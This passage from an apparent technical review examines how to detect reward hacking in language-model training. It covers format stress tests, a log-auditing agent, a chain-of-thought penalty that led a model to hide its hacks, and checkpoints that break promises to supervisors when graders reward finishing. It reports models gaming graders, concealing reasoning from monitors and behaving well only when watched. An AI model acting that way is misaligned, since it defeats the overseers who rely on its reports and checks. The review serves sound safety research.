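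The formula for G has a more basic problem. The paper states that G lies between 0 and 1, but its own example of a gamed answer has a Δfmt of 0.31 and a Δcnt of −0.12, which gives a G of about 1.6. When an alteration raises the score, its Δ is negative and G is no longer a share. If Δfmt were 0.10 and Δcnt −0.15, G would be −2 and the answer would pass, even though only its formatting was raising its score. If reformatting raised an answer's score by 0.2 and paraphrasing raised it by 0.1, G would be 0.67 and the test would flag the answer. Developers could avoid this by setting negative Δ values to zero and flagging an answer only if Δfmt is clearly positive.

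Akter and colleagues also present a theorem that if G is above 0.6, the judge overrates the answer by at least 1.5 × Δcnt, apart from small allowances for errors in the meaning checks. But their proof leaves out the possibility that the judge underrates the altered versions. Suppose people would give an answer 8 with or without headings, while the judge gives it 8 with headings, 5 without them and 7 after a paraphrase. G is then 0.75, so by the theorem the judge overrates the answer by at least 1.5 points, even though it gave the same score as people would. A high G is good evidence that the judge is sensitive to format, but it doesn't prove that the judge overrated a particular answer.

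The paper reports even better results for the stress test in games and simulated robotics, with 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 episodes. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same precision and recall on the same number of episodes, but for six detectors that look for unusual rewards and behaviour without altering anything. The 2026 paper still describes these six detectors in an appendix, so its results for games and robots are not evidence that the stress test works.

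The early warning is doubtful too. The paper's protocol uses the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarm before the sixth, but the alarms in the summarisation runs came at checkpoints 4 and 3. If the decline came three checkpoints after each alarm, waiting until the sixth would have left a lead of one checkpoint in one run and none in the other. The paper also counts quality as having declined only when the human win rate drops below 50%, so a fall from 70% to 51% would not count. In the experiment on responding to alarms, the untreated policy had a win rate of 52.1%, so its quality had not declined by this definition.

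Some of the 8.3-point gain in win rate probably didn't come from detection, since extra compute alone raised the rate to 54.2%. Lowering the scores of flagged answers worked as well by itself as all three responses together (60.4%), yet the combination reached only 57.6% when it kept this penalty but didn't vary the judge. The researchers didn't run the obvious comparison, a format penalty applied throughout training without a detector. Such a penalty might have helped just as much.

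Comparisons between versions of the system are more useful, though they come from the same data. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.734 for the full system and 0.694 without the stress test. The labelled data contained only about 200 gamed answers, so this is modest evidence that the test helps. Prompting the judge to resist manipulation alone reduced the share of gamed answers from 19.2% to 12.4%, and combining such a judge with the full system raised F1 to 0.789.

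### Alterations that change too little or too much

The meaning checks undermine half of the test because they apply to the content versions as well as the format versions. A paraphrase that passes them has the same content as the original, so Δcnt measures how much wording affects the judge's score. A perfect judge would give every version the same score, so G would depend on random variation. If Δfmt were 0.02 and Δcnt 0.01, the test would flag the answer because of a difference of two hundredths of a point.

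The content versions contributed less than the format versions. Leaving them out lowered F1 from 0.734 to 0.717, while leaving out the format versions lowered it to 0.696, almost the same as dropping the stress test entirely. It would make more sense to change the substance deliberately, by deleting a key fact or inserting an error, and check that the score falls. Developers would also need to grade the same answer several times to learn how large a score difference must be to exceed normal variation.

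*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model asked to change one feature of an answer tends to change others too. GPT-4o, for instance, corrected typos almost every time, whatever it was asked to change. The paper's remedy is to rewrite the answer twice and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. This table applies the method to an invented answer for which bullet points add 1.2 to the score and typos subtract 1.0.

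| Version | Bullet points | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 6.0 |
| Rewritten as paragraphs | No | No | 5.8 |
| Rewritten again with bullet points | Yes | No | 7.0 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of only 0.2 for bullet points, because the corrected typos hide most of it. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct figure, 1.2. Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting is accurate on average if the side effects are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature being tested. Neither condition will hold exactly, but the method would be an easy improvement to the stress test.

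Some sensitivity to format is reasonable, since headings can make a long answer easier to use. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) allows for this by showing people the same altered pairs. If a reward model prefers the version with more jargon 70% of the time and people prefer it 40% of the time, the reward model overvalues jargon. If people also prefer it 70% of the time, there may be nothing to correct. The stress test has no such human baseline, apart from the labels that set its threshold.

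### Exploits that don't depend on format

Altering an output's format can't expose a trick that survives the change. Akter and colleagues collected 150 examples of each of three such tricks and measured how many each detector caught. The three detectors included one for invalid reasoning.

| Type of exploit | Stress test | Correlation tracking | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
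| Confident fabrication | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test flags 12% of sycophantic answers but also about 6% of sound ones, so it is not much better at detecting sycophancy than flagging answers at random. Without correlation tracking, the combined system would be useful only against formatting exploits.

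But tracking the correlation with human ratings requires labels throughout training, and the paper's protocol needs them mainly during calibration. In the experiments, people supplied labels throughout. The 1,200 pairs, spread evenly over 32 combinations and ten checkpoints, would come to fewer than four per combination at each checkpoint, so the reported correlations must come from pooled or additional labels. Developers would need far more at each checkpoint. With 100 rated answers at each of two checkpoints, a fall from 0.84 to 0.69 is about 2.6 times its standard error, but with 15 at each, even a fall from 0.84 to 0.61 could easily be chance.

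The correlation can also fall without exploitation. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.65. If quality varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.84. If training then makes the answers more alike and halves that standard deviation, the correlation drops to 0.61, though the judge is as accurate as before. These correlations match those from the summarisation runs.

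The opposite mistake is also possible. If every answer ends with the same flattering sentence and the judge gives each one an extra point for it, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings doesn't change. Developers should therefore check the correlation and also compare the judge's average score with the average human rating. If they already collect human ratings at every checkpoint, the average rating directly measures whether the answers are getting better.

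### When few answers are gamed

Precision depends on how common gaming is. People judged about 17% of the answers in the labelled data to be gamed, but an early warning has to work when the share is much lower. The next table shows what the system would flag among 10,000 answers, given the reported recall of 78.6% and false-positive rate (the share of sound answers wrongly flagged) of 6.2%.

| Answers that are gamed | Gamed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Precision |
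|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,572 | 496 | 76% |
| 10% | 786 | 558 | 58% |
| 5% | 393 | 589 | 40% |
| 2% | 157 | 608 | 21% |
| 1% | 79 | 614 | 11% |

When 2% of the answers are gamed, the system flags about four sound answers for every gamed one, so lowering the scores of all flagged answers would mostly penalize sound ones. Stricter meaning checks reduce the false-positive rate to 3.1%, which raises precision to 32% when 2% of answers are gamed, but they also reduce recall to 71.3%.

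An alarm for the whole batch copes better than a verdict on each answer. With no gaming at all, the system would flag 6.2% of answers, and it would reach the 10% that triggers a response when about 5% are gamed. Developers can estimate the gamed share from the flagged share:

gamed share = (flagged share − 0.062) / (0.786 − 0.062)

If the system flags 7.6% of answers, the estimated true share is 2%. The standard error is 2.6 percentage points for a batch of 200 answers, so the true share could well be zero. It falls to 0.8 points for 2,000 answers.

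The estimate depends on the false-positive rate, which isn't stable. The rate rose to 14.8% when Akter and colleagues loosened the meaning checks, enough to trigger a response in a batch with no gamed answers. It was 12.3% for policies they had deliberately trained to evade the stress test. It is therefore sensible to run the test on the starting policy first and look for an increase over that baseline. When an alarm goes off, changing the judge for all answers is safer than penalising individual ones, because it doesn't require knowing which are gamed.

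### Reward hacking with a known starting point

Human labels make it hard to tell when exploitation began, and so whether an alarm was early or late. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by building a known flaw into the reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge grades an answer against the rubric, and a second judge adds 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen trick. The policy is trained only on the total, but the researchers record both scores.

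They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following prompts. The tricks were particular words or phrases, a warm closing tone, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the tricks were probably too rare for the policy to find in time.

The start of hacking is defined as the point where the average bonus and the trick's share of high-scoring answers both pass their thresholds. The reported date is the most common one across 12 pairs of thresholds. An average bonus of 0.10 means that one answer in five uses the trick, so this date marks when the trick becomes common, not when quality starts to fall.

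| Run | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (range) | RHDA's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench, phrases | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |

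The odds ratio compares how often the trick appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, meaning that the odds of finding it in a good answer were about half those in a poor one. Tricks with low odds ratios took much longer to become common, presumably because the poor quality of the answers containing them cancelled out much of the bonus. This pattern is suggestive at best, since there were only six runs and the two in which the trick became common late both involved self-praise.

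Once hacking began, it could spread fast. In the HealthBench run with phrases, the share of high-scoring answers that used the trick rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. A developer who tested a checkpoint every 100 steps might find almost no hacking at one checkpoint and frequent hacking at the next. The rigid format spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and raising or lowering the bonus hardly changed this. Even when asked directly to use that format, the model did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other tricks.

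### Finding the start from training logs

Wang and colleagues used these runs to test RHDA, an AI agent that searches training logs for reward hacking. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about the trick, and counts how often the trick appears at steps in between. It then narrows down when the trick quickly became more common and reads high-scoring answers from around that time. In one HealthBench run, it found answers that ended by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more.

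With Qwen3.5-plus, RHDA's estimates of when exploitation began were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The format run, where the start was hardest to define, accounted for 82 of them. The same model in Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 steps, so RHDA's search procedure seems to help. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps missed three of the six cases, whether or not it could see the scores. A friendly closing looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when answers are compared over time.

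RHDA searched the logs after the runs had finished, when the trick was already obvious in the late answers, so it is not yet an early-warning system. Spotting the same trick at step 95, with no later steps to compare, would be much harder. The researchers scored it only on the six runs with hacking. They report no false-alarm rate for the two clean runs, which would have been too few to estimate one anyway. A developer whose runs are mostly clean would need to know how often the agent finds hacking where there is none.

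The method was also better at detecting when exploitation began than at identifying what the exploit was. In the HealthBench run that rewarded a warm tone, it labeled the exploit as padding with commentary about the answer. When it used a different model, it described self-praise as a formatting template. A developer who took these labels literally would fix the wrong flaw.

Altering the answers could provide the missing check. If the agent flags a closing phrase as a possible exploit, developers can delete it from a few hundred answers and have the training judge score them again. Deletion doesn't require a language model to rewrite the answers, so it avoids most of the side effects that Reber and colleagues describe. If the scores barely move, the judge is probably not rewarding that phrase, and the agent needs to look for something else. Wang and colleagues didn't try this, but CHERRL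 would be a good place to start because the correct answer is known for every run.

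## Keeping the checks out of the training signal

A reference panel or stress test gives independent evidence about a policy only while the policy is under no pressure to score well on it. Developers create that pressure if they add the check to the reward, and a weaker form of it if they keep choosing the checkpoints that score best on the check. A policy that can infer what a check measures may also score well on it without any training on it.

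### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends this monitoring but warns that it may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that damaged this check. A penalty for reward hacking also reached the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, call this an accident and give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26%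 more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the hacking got worse. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the fall in mentions.

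Training can put pressure on a model's reasoning even when developers don't score it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty learned to hack while their reasoning described solving the problem honestly. This is probably because the starting policy's reasoning describes honest attempts, and the penalty discourages the model from writing anything else. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

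It therefore makes sense to measure that control before relying on the reasoning as a check. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

A developer who tests 50 checkpoints on held-out prompts and releases the best one is doing best-of-50 selection, using that check to score them. Even though no policy was trained on the check, the selection still favours checkpoints that the check overrates.

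Part of the top-scoring checkpoint's lead is luck. In the earlier example of when to stop, the test has 500 prompts, and for any two checkpoints, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of them. Each checkpoint's score then has an independent error of about 1 percentage point. The table shows how far the highest score will exceed the true score, on average, if all the checkpoints are equally good.

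| Checkpoints compared | Excess with 500 prompts | Excess with 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |

Testing the winner again on new prompts removes this excess, but it doesn't remove the check's own biases. Suppose a developer trains 50 policies with different settings and picks the one that a reference panel rates highest. Across runs, the standard deviation is 2 points for true quality, 1.5 for the panel's bias toward certain styles, and 1 for sampling error. If these vary independently and follow normal distributions, the winner will score about 6.1 points above the average run. Quality accounts for 3.3 of those points, style bias for 1.9, and sampling error for 0.8. New prompts would correct only the sampling error, which is less than a third of the total error.

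Still, using the check to choose a checkpoint exerts much less optimization pressure than training on it. Choosing among 50 checkpoints can pass at most 5.6 bits of information (log₂ 50) from the check to the released policy. A thousand training steps with 256 answers each would give the policy 256,000 of the check's grades to learn from.

Luck can add more when choices are repeated on the same test set, though. A developer might pick the best of five recipes, make five variants of the winner, and repeat this for ten rounds. This tests only 50 policies, but the choices could have led to any of 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, final recipes. With an error of 1 point, the limit σ√(2 log m) on how much luck can add rises from 2.8 points for a single choice among 50 to 5.7. That is a worst case, but a test set that a team has used for months to tune its recipe deserves some suspicion. One defence is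 *The Ladder*, a method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for machine learning competitions. It reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, so contestants can't build on small lucky gains.

### Random test sets

Developers can also specialise in what a test covers without overfitting to any particular question. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which an evaluator knows some of the tasks that matter to society and a developer may know others. The evaluator announces how it will choose the test, the developer trains a model, and the developer's payoff is the model's score.

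If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve anything else. If the evaluator draws one task at random from a private set, the developer does best by maximising average performance over every task it thinks might come up. When the developer's expectations match what matters to society, the resulting model is also the best one for society. The evaluator can also encourage work on tasks that the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the developer believes they might be on the test.

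But a score on one task is very noisy. Using k tasks cuts the variance to about σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of scores between tasks, and it also shows the developer k tasks per round. Truong and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting harm after t rounds, which grows in proportion to

kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of possible tasks. The bound is loose. It multiplies this fraction by four times the largest difference that two models can show on any task, and the actual harm can't exceed that difference, so the bound is uninformative once the developer has seen N/3 tasks. With 10,000 possible tasks and 100 revealed each week, that takes about 33 weeks.

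The evaluator can counteract the leak by finding gaps in the test and shifting it towards them. If each round replaces a share ρ of the test distribution, the best number of tasks per round is

k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

provided that ρN is greater than σ². With 10,000 possible prompts marked right or wrong (σ = 0.45) and ρ = 0.05, k is about 10. A score from ten prompts has a standard error of 14 percentage points, which is useless for comparing checkpoints. The formula simply adds variance to misalignment as if a unit of each mattered equally, and a developer who needs precise results should weight variance more heavily. Revealing only the total score, and not the prompts, should also slow the leak.

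Truong and colleagues simulated the game with 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark. They sorted the questions by eight underlying skills, four of which the evaluator knew. Without correction, the misalignment kept growing, and grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. With correction, it peaked and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating rarely. The researchers observe that many benchmarks operate this way by default.

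In this game the developer exploits the test, whereas in reward hacking the policy does. The results apply best to a company where one team tunes the training recipe and another holds the tests. Drawing prompts at random keeps the first team from specialising but does not correct for a biased judge.

### When the policy anticipates the grader

Secrecy and random draws protect a check from developers who would tune to it, but protect it less well from a reward-seeking policy, which acts on its reasoning about what a grader probably wants. Reward hacking doesn't require reward-seeking, and Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that a model can also seek reward without hacking. For example, a coding model that could cheat on its unit tests may refrain because a grader would probably notice. It then behaves as intended, but perhaps only while it expects someone to check.

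These two kinds of good behaviour look the same from outside. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. Choose two opposite habits that make no difference to quality. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.
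2. Have a language model write thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages set in a world where the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. Fine-tune one copy of the policy on them.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and subtract the second copy's rate of comprehensions from the first's.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A policy that followed the users would have a negative gap. The documents have to describe a grader whose preference conflicts with someone else's, because a model that learns only that graders like comprehensions may infer that users like them too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works less well, since capable models may disbelieve it or recognise that they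 are being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code in the users' style.

To validate the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. A version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

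Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences on the model tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. Differences in influence among the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

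They also tested whether the model would keep a promise, which matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with about 300 trials per figure.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
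|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the change came almost entirely from learning that the grader valued honesty. The gap also grew on a second test about falsifying regulatory reports. This was one training run, and the trend was stronger on some coding evaluations than on others. Safety training might also have changed the result, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

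A good score on a test that the model recognises can mean little. The late checkpoint could look 91% honest on a test it took to be grading honesty, but only 13% honest on one it took to be grading results. Reading the model's reasoning would help only partly, because in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints acted to please the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts but mentioned it in only 30 to 32%.

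Developers can't fix this just by adding more tests of the same kind to the training data. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that training against bad behaviour may only teach the model what is rewarded, and they recommend auditing checkpoints during training. Their measure might also stop working if developers trained on it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the measure works partly because models haven't yet learned to distrust such documents.

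### Which scores may do what

These results suggest that developers should decide before training what each score may influence.

| Permitted use | Scores | When to replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the reward | The reward model or training judge, its rubric, penalties for known exploits | When an audit or a failed check reveals a new exploit |
| Stop a run or choose a checkpoint | The reference panel, correctness tests on held-out prompts, alarms from a detector, signs of cheating in the written reasoning | When the likely excess from repeated choices is as large as the improvement that developers want to detect |
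| Appear in the final report only | New prompts that resemble ordinary use, graded by people or by judges that played no part in the run; the measure of reward-seeking | After every report that leads to a change in training |

For the 500-prompt test above, a team looking for improvements of 2 points should replace the prompts after comparing about 20 checkpoints, or sooner if each choice builds on the last. It can also compare the latest policy's scores on the old prompts and on new ones of the same difficulty. If the old score is higher by more than twice the standard error of the difference, the team's decisions have probably overfit to the old prompts. The judge's biases are a better reason to replace it than this overfitting.

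New tests take work to create, and Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. They also acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to audit, though developers could publish each set of prompts once they retire it.

A check can be useful without supplying reward, as long as developers act on it. If the panel's scores fall and the run continues, they have only recorded the failure, which is a good argument against having only final reports. They can instead return to an earlier checkpoint, which uses very little information from the check. They can also use a failed check to find out what is wrong with the scorer. For example, if the panel keeps rejecting answers that mention urgent care without giving a reason, developers can rewrite that criterion and train again without using any of the panel's grades.

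Lowering the reward of every answer that a detector flags makes the detector part of the scorer. Developers then need a different check to tell whether the policy has stopped exploiting the scorer or has learned to avoid the detector. They also need a different check after repairing the scorer. For example, if they train a policy to keep promises about restricted tools, they should test it on promises in an unrelated task, using a prompt that doesn't suggest anyone is grading honesty.

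## Validating the protocol against human judgement

Reference panels, stress tests and held-out scores all substitute for careful human judgement. To find out how far to trust them, developers need people to judge some of the same answers.

### Choosing the answers and the raters

Most of the sample should come from the trained policy, because scorers can become less accurate on its answers. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, for example, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) reranked search systems' results with Umbrela, a language model judge, and compared its ratings with those of human assessors. Reranking improved the results, but Umbrela and the assessors then disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors'.

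The answers people judge should include a random sample and a set on which the scorers disagree. The random sample shows how often a judge is wrong overall, but it may contain too few disputed answers to show which scorer is right when they conflict. Developers have to weight the two groups before combining them, because disputed answers are overrepresented. Suppose scorers disagree on 10% of answers, and a judge is right on 60% of those and 90% of the rest. Its true accuracy is 87%, but a sample split equally between disputed and undisputed answers would suggest 75%.

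Raters should see the answers in random order, without the names of the models or the scorers' verdicts. Dietz and colleagues warn that people who see a model's label may simply approve it. Several people should judge each answer independently, because one person's labels can't show how much reasonable people differ.

### Measuring agreement

The share of verdicts on which two raters agree can be misleading. If each accepts 90% of answers at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

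κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If these two raters agree on 91% of answers, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, shows why it matters to correct agreement for chance. Three people labelled whether agents had obeyed the hidden instructions, without seeing any judge's verdict. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with them on only 17.5% of cases, but its kappa was 0.53. Most agents had not obeyed, so it could agree with people most of the time and still miss 24 of the 60 cases in which they said the agent had obeyed.

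The average kappa between two people in this study was 0.85, and a committee of judges reached 0.92 against the people's consensus. The committee may still be no better than a person, because a consensus contains fewer random mistakes than one person's labels. Suppose three raters are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes on yes-or-no questions. Any two of them agree on 82% of answers. A judge that is also right 90% of the time agrees with their majority on 88%, so it looks better than the raters even though it is equally accurate. A fair comparison would test the judge and each rater against the same other people. Measuring human agreement on the answers being judged is also better than borrowing a figure from similar benchmarks, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for their panel.

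Developers should compare the protocol's individual verdicts with people's, as well as its overall rankings. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which automatic measures ranked the systems exactly as people did, but the measures' correlation with people's individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the fair comparison into a statistical test of whether a judge can replace a human rater:

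1. Have at least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and have the judge label it too.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining people agree with the judge, and what share agree with the person set aside.
3. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and give the person a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. In a tie, both get a point.
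4. Test whether the judge's average is significantly higher than the person's average minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

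Suppose the judge and one rater tie on 70 of 100 items, the judge does better on 12 and the rater does better on 18. The judge does at least as well as the rater on 82% of items, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 88%. With a margin of 0.2, the judge wins (p = 0.006), but with a margin of 0.1 it doesn't (p = 0.23). A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the result depends on a margin that developers choose.

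Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Many passed on simpler tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews. None passed on MT-Bench, the dataset most like judging a policy, in which experts choose the better of two conversations. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of MT-Bench items. Each expert had labelled only about 82 items, so there may have been too little data for the test to detect an adequate judge.

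The test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens when hundreds of crowd workers each label a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three labels with the judge's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If agreement among people is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement with the judge included must be reliably above 0.56.

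Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt and in 95 when each judge used the best of several prompts. However, trying several prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often sufficient. The researchers advise against using the test when agreement among people is below 0.2, because the judge then has little shared opinion to match.

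Both tests average over the whole sample, so they can miss a rare exploit. If 2% of answers contain a trick that fools only the judge, a sample of 100 will have about two such answers, too few to affect the result.

### What a small check can't establish

Many papers rely on much less evidence. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, checked its judges against 31 human labels. After the researchers excluded unclear cases, each of the two judges matched the human label on 19 of 25. If those cases had been chosen at random, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 57% to 89%. But the researchers deliberately focused on difficult cases, so they rightly call the check an audit of disagreements, not an estimate of accuracy. The check was still useful because it showed that the human label contradicted both judges on 5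 of the 23 cases where they agreed.

A perfect result on 30 random answers would be only weak evidence against an error rate below 10%, because a judge that is wrong 9% of the time has about a 6% chance of making no mistakes in 30. An exploit present in 2% of answers would be absent from the sample 55% of the time. If one author did all the labelling, the check also couldn't separate the judge's mistakes from that author's opinions.

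A larger sample with one rater has the same problem. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 matched one person's labels on 93.3% of 150 cases, with a kappa of 0.83. This agreement is good, but a second person might not have agreed as often.

*CHASE* (2026) used three co-authors as raters to check a judge that supplied part of a training reward. The kappas between pairs of raters were 0.47, 0.48 and 0.70, so they often disagreed. The paper nevertheless calls the judge "highly reliable" because its scores correlated at 0.84 with the raters' average. The 100 answers they rated came from the base model, people and synthetic examples, but apparently not from the trained policy, so the check couldn't show whether that policy had learned to exploit the judge.

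### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Developers can also use human labels to correct a judge's result. Suppose a judge compares the trained policy's answers with a baseline's on 5,000 pairs and picks the trained policy's answer in 62%. People and the judge both label another 300 random pairs and disagree on 60. In 42 of those, the judge picks the trained policy's answer and people pick the baseline's, and in the other 18 the choices are reversed.

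The judge therefore overstates the win rate by (42 − 18)/300, or 8 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 54%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method, called prediction-powered inference, with several alternatives. The variance of the corrected rate has two parts:

variance = 0.62 × 0.38 / 5,000 + (0.20 − 0.08²) / 300

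The standard error of the estimated human win rate reflects uncertainty from both the judge's 5,000 verdicts and the estimate of the judge's bias. The uncertainty in the bias estimate depends on the share of pairs on which the judge disagrees with people, which is 0.20. The combined standard error is 2.6 points, so the 95% margin is about 5 points either way. The human win rate could be anywhere from 49% to 59%, so the developer can't yet be confident that people prefer the trained policy.

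The 300 human labels alone would give 55%, plus or minus 5.6 points. The judge's 5,000 verdicts add only about as much precision as 58 extra human labels, because the judge disagrees with people on a fifth of the pairs and only the 300 human labels can show which side the disagreements favour. Even with a million verdicts from the judge, the margin would still be 5.0 points.

The next table adds two of the alternatives, with results calculated from the same figures.

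| Method | Win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | ±1.3 points, ignoring bias |
| Human labels alone | 55% | ±5.6 points |
| Judge corrected by human labels | 54% | ±5.2 points |
| Same correction, with less weight on the judge | 54% | ±4.6 points |
| Correction from the judge's two error rates | 53% | ±7.9 points |

The method that gives the judge less weight starts from the human win rate on the 300 pairs. It then takes the judge's win rate on the 5,000 pairs minus its win rate on the 300, and adds a fraction of that difference, which works best here at 0.58. Chen and colleagues show that, in large samples, no unbiased method is more precise for yes-or-no labels. The last method, which comes from medical testing, estimates how often the judge is wrong when people prefer the trained policy and how often when they prefer the baseline, then uses those error rates to correct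 the judge's win rate. It does worse than using the human labels alone.

A weaker judge can also make the plain correction worse than human labels alone. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human preferences between models' answers. With that much disagreement and the same 8-point bias, the margin in the example would be 6.4 points.

The correction is valid only for the policy and the kind of prompt it was measured on. If the policy learns to exploit the judge, the judge's bias grows, so subtracting the 8 points measured at an earlier checkpoint would hide the increase that developers are looking for. They need new human labels for each checkpoint whose win rate they report.

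### When training misleads the raters

These methods treat people's verdicts as correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions with known answers. In one task, a policy read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy wrote programs. The researchers trained the story policy against two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on votes from Chatbot Arena.

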